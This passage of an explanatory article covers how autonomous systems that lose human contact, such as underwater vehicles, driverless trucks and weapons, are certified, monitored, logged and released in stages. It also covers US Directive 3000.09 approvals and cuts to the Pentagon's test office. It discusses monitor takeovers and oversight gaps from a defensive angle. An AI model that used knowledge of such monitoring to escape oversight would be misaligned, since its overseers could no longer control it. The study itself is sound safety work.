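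The guidebook also recommends certifying a system task by task. Certifiers could approve the underwater vehicle to survey open seabed for 72 hours but not to inspect a pipeline, even for an hour. They can approve more tasks as evidence accumulates that the vehicle can do them. The Department of Defense concedes that judging complex decisions may be partly subjective. Separate certificates also don't show that the vehicle can combine tasks, since a survey might leave too little charge for the inspection after it.

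Testing continues after release, because AI components rely on models or training data that may stop matching the system's surroundings. On-board monitors can check for this during a mission, and maintenance staff can check between missions. The guidebook does not claim that its methods are "sufficient to guarantee success", and describes itself as a snapshot that will need updating. A programme can therefore follow all its advice without showing that its system is fit to be left alone.

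### Recording why the system acted

If the underwater vehicle hits a rock, its track shows where it went but not why. Its sonar may have missed the rock, its planner may have routed it through too narrow a gap, or its rudder may have jammed. Depending on the cause, the fix could be a new sensor, a change to the planner or a repair.

The guidebook proposes "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording a system's sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then tell whether a failure came from poor perception, poor reasoning or a hardware fault. They can also change one factor, such as visibility, and see which internal steps change.

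The recordings can reveal lucky successes too. Suppose the vehicle never detected the rock and missed it only because it happened to turn towards its next waypoint. A pass/fail score would count this as a success, but the recording would show a perception fault that could sink the vehicle on another route.

Such instruments cost money and can produce more data than people can analyse. A neural network's internal numbers may also be hard to interpret. The Department of Defense notes that the method lacks resources. Designers have to add the recording early, because a vehicle that has already left can't supply data it never stored.

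### Lengthening the gap in stages

Under staged release, engineers start with short gaps and allow longer ones only after examining what happened. A rule for the underwater vehicle might be:

1. Send it out for 3 hours at a time, then 8, then 24, then 72.
2. Recover the full log after every run, including runs that seemed to go well.
3. Explain every monitor takeover, and check how close each assumption came to failing.
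4. Lengthen the gap or make the conditions harder, but never both at once.
5. Return to shorter gaps if an assumption fails or an update changes the vehicle's decisions.

One good run at each length is not enough, because a system that has run for a given time without failure has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance of surviving 72 hours unsupervised after 27 failure-free one-day runs, or 648 hours. A 99% chance would take 297 such runs. Few owners could do that many, so the decision also depends on the rest of the assurance case.

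The formula also counts every hour as equal, although some faults appear only late in a run. Evidence from the one-day stage therefore carries over unevenly:

| Evidence from 24-hour runs | Use for a 72-hour gap |
|---|---|
| Rate of faults that are equally likely in any hour | Carries over if the conditions and software stay the same |
| Behaviour when contact ends and returns | Mostly carries over, but the clock has longer to drift and more commands may be waiting |
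| Proofs | Carry over if their assumptions cover the longer period |
| Battery use, memory use and navigation error | Known only for the first 24 hours; the trend may help |
| Performance in shallow, calm water | Doesn't carry over to deep water or strong currents |

Extrapolating a trend can be risky. Suppose the vehicle's estimate of its position is wrong by 480 metres after 24 hours. If the error grows steadily, it will reach 1,440 metres after 72 hours, but if it grows with the square of time, it will reach 4,320 metres. Engineers can tell the two apart by tracking the vehicle throughout the run, because the error after 12 hours would be 240 metres in the first case and 120 in the second.

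The first 72-hour run should therefore be a planned blackout, with a ship close enough to rescue the vehicle. After that, the vehicle should be left alone only for as long as the weakest part of the case supports. If the sonar that measures the current is broken and forecasts are reliable for only 48 hours, the vehicle should be back within 48 hours, even if everything else supports 72.

An owner can apply the same rule to a software agent by leaving it alone for an hour, then an evening, then a weekend. These stages are quick, but the owner should repeat them after replacing the underlying model, because a new model can change any of the agent's decisions.

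### When the logs arrive late or never

Staged release depends on data from the runs, and a machine out of contact may be unable to send much. If the underwater vehicle records a megabyte a second, it has about 260 gigabytes after 72 hours. An acoustic link carrying 1,000 bits a second would take 66 years to send that. In a ten-minute contact it could send 75 kilobytes, so the designers have to choose beforehand what to send first. Takeovers by the monitor, failed assumptions and the remaining charge are more urgent than a complete track.

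Missing logs are likely to come from the worst runs. Suppose 20 vehicles go out for 72 hours, and 18 return with clean logs while two disappear. Counting only the recovered logs gives no failures in 18 runs, for a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate. If the missing vehicles count as failures, the observed rate is 10% and the bound rises to 28%. The analyst should count the missing vehicles as failures, even though a fishing net may have caught one, because the claim was that the vehicles would return.

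Designers can recover more of this evidence by fitting a recorder that detaches and floats to the surface when the vehicle is in trouble. It won't help under ice, and the vehicle may fail before releasing it.

Logs that arrive late may describe outdated software. If vehicles stay away for six months and developers issue new software every month, each log comes from a version that is six updates old. The developers can freeze the software until the logs return, which delays repairs, or argue that the updates didn't affect the behaviour in question. They shouldn't lengthen the gap because no bad news has arrived, since early in a six-month gap they would hear nothing even if the fleet had sunk.

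### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 assigns part of this decision for US autonomous weapons to senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

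The directive also requires realistic testing, including analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. After the first operational tests, the military must keep collecting data and test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require new tests. The owner must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that would require more testing. The Department of Defense also recommends applying these principles to autonomous systems that aren't weapons.

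Several of these duties depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2024). Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he blamed redundant and non-essential work for slowing the delivery of weapons. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems at the time, CBS News reported.

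The order cut nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects between January and June 2026, and its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

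Oversight is especially limited for weapons on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, even though the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes. The responsible service may still have tested an unlisted programme well, but outsiders are less likely to find out. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office had removed all public reports from its website by August.

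The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty update of Directive 3000.09 could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*). He added that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents so that host countries restrict American bases. An assurance case for a weapon operating under jamming would have to treat such deliberate triggering as a likely attack, and someone with enough time and expertise would have to check the case.

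### Whether to send the system at all

Some people argue that certain systems should never operate where nobody can intervene, however good the evidence looks. Others reply that refusing to use these systems also harms people. Both can be right. Suppose, for example, that truck drivers supply remote villages by a dangerous road, and ten people die in crashes each year. Driverless trucks would be out of contact for most of the route. Based on the evidence, there is an 80% chance that they would cause two deaths a year and a 20% chance that they would cause 30.

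| Choice for the first year | Deaths if the trucks are good | Deaths if they are bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the drivers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replace a tenth of them | 9.2 | 12 | 9.8 |
| Replace all of them | 2 | 30 | 7.6 |

Replacing every driver saves the most lives on average, but has a one-in-five chance of tripling the deaths. Replacing a tenth of them gives up most of the possible savings in the first year, but causes far fewer extra deaths if the trucks are bad. It also helps show whether they are bad, because bad trucks would have a 95% chance of causing at least one death that year, compared with 18% for good trucks. A ban avoids the risk of extra deaths, but ten people would still die every year, and it would never produce the evidence that could justify lifting it.

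The argument for autonomy is much stronger for a space probe. Akatsuki had to fire its engine while Venus blocked its signal, so requiring contact would have ruled out trying to enter orbit. The burn failed, which delayed the mission by five years but endangered nobody.

Weapons are a harder case. Human Rights Watch wants national laws and an international treaty that prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Its objections apply to autonomous weapons in general, but they are more serious when contact is lost, because nobody can stop a mistaken attack. Staged release also works less well for weapons, since a failure at an early stage may kill a bystander who never agreed to take part. However, forces that refuse autonomy may fail missions and lose people when an enemy jams their links.

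The case for refusing to leave a system alone is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, would harm outsiders and could be triggered by an enemy, and when people could do the job another way. But the refusal can apply to one task instead of the whole machine. A drone that has lost contact could be allowed to navigate, avoid aircraft and fly home, but not to attack a new target, much as the 2012 version of the directive required of semi-autonomous weapons.
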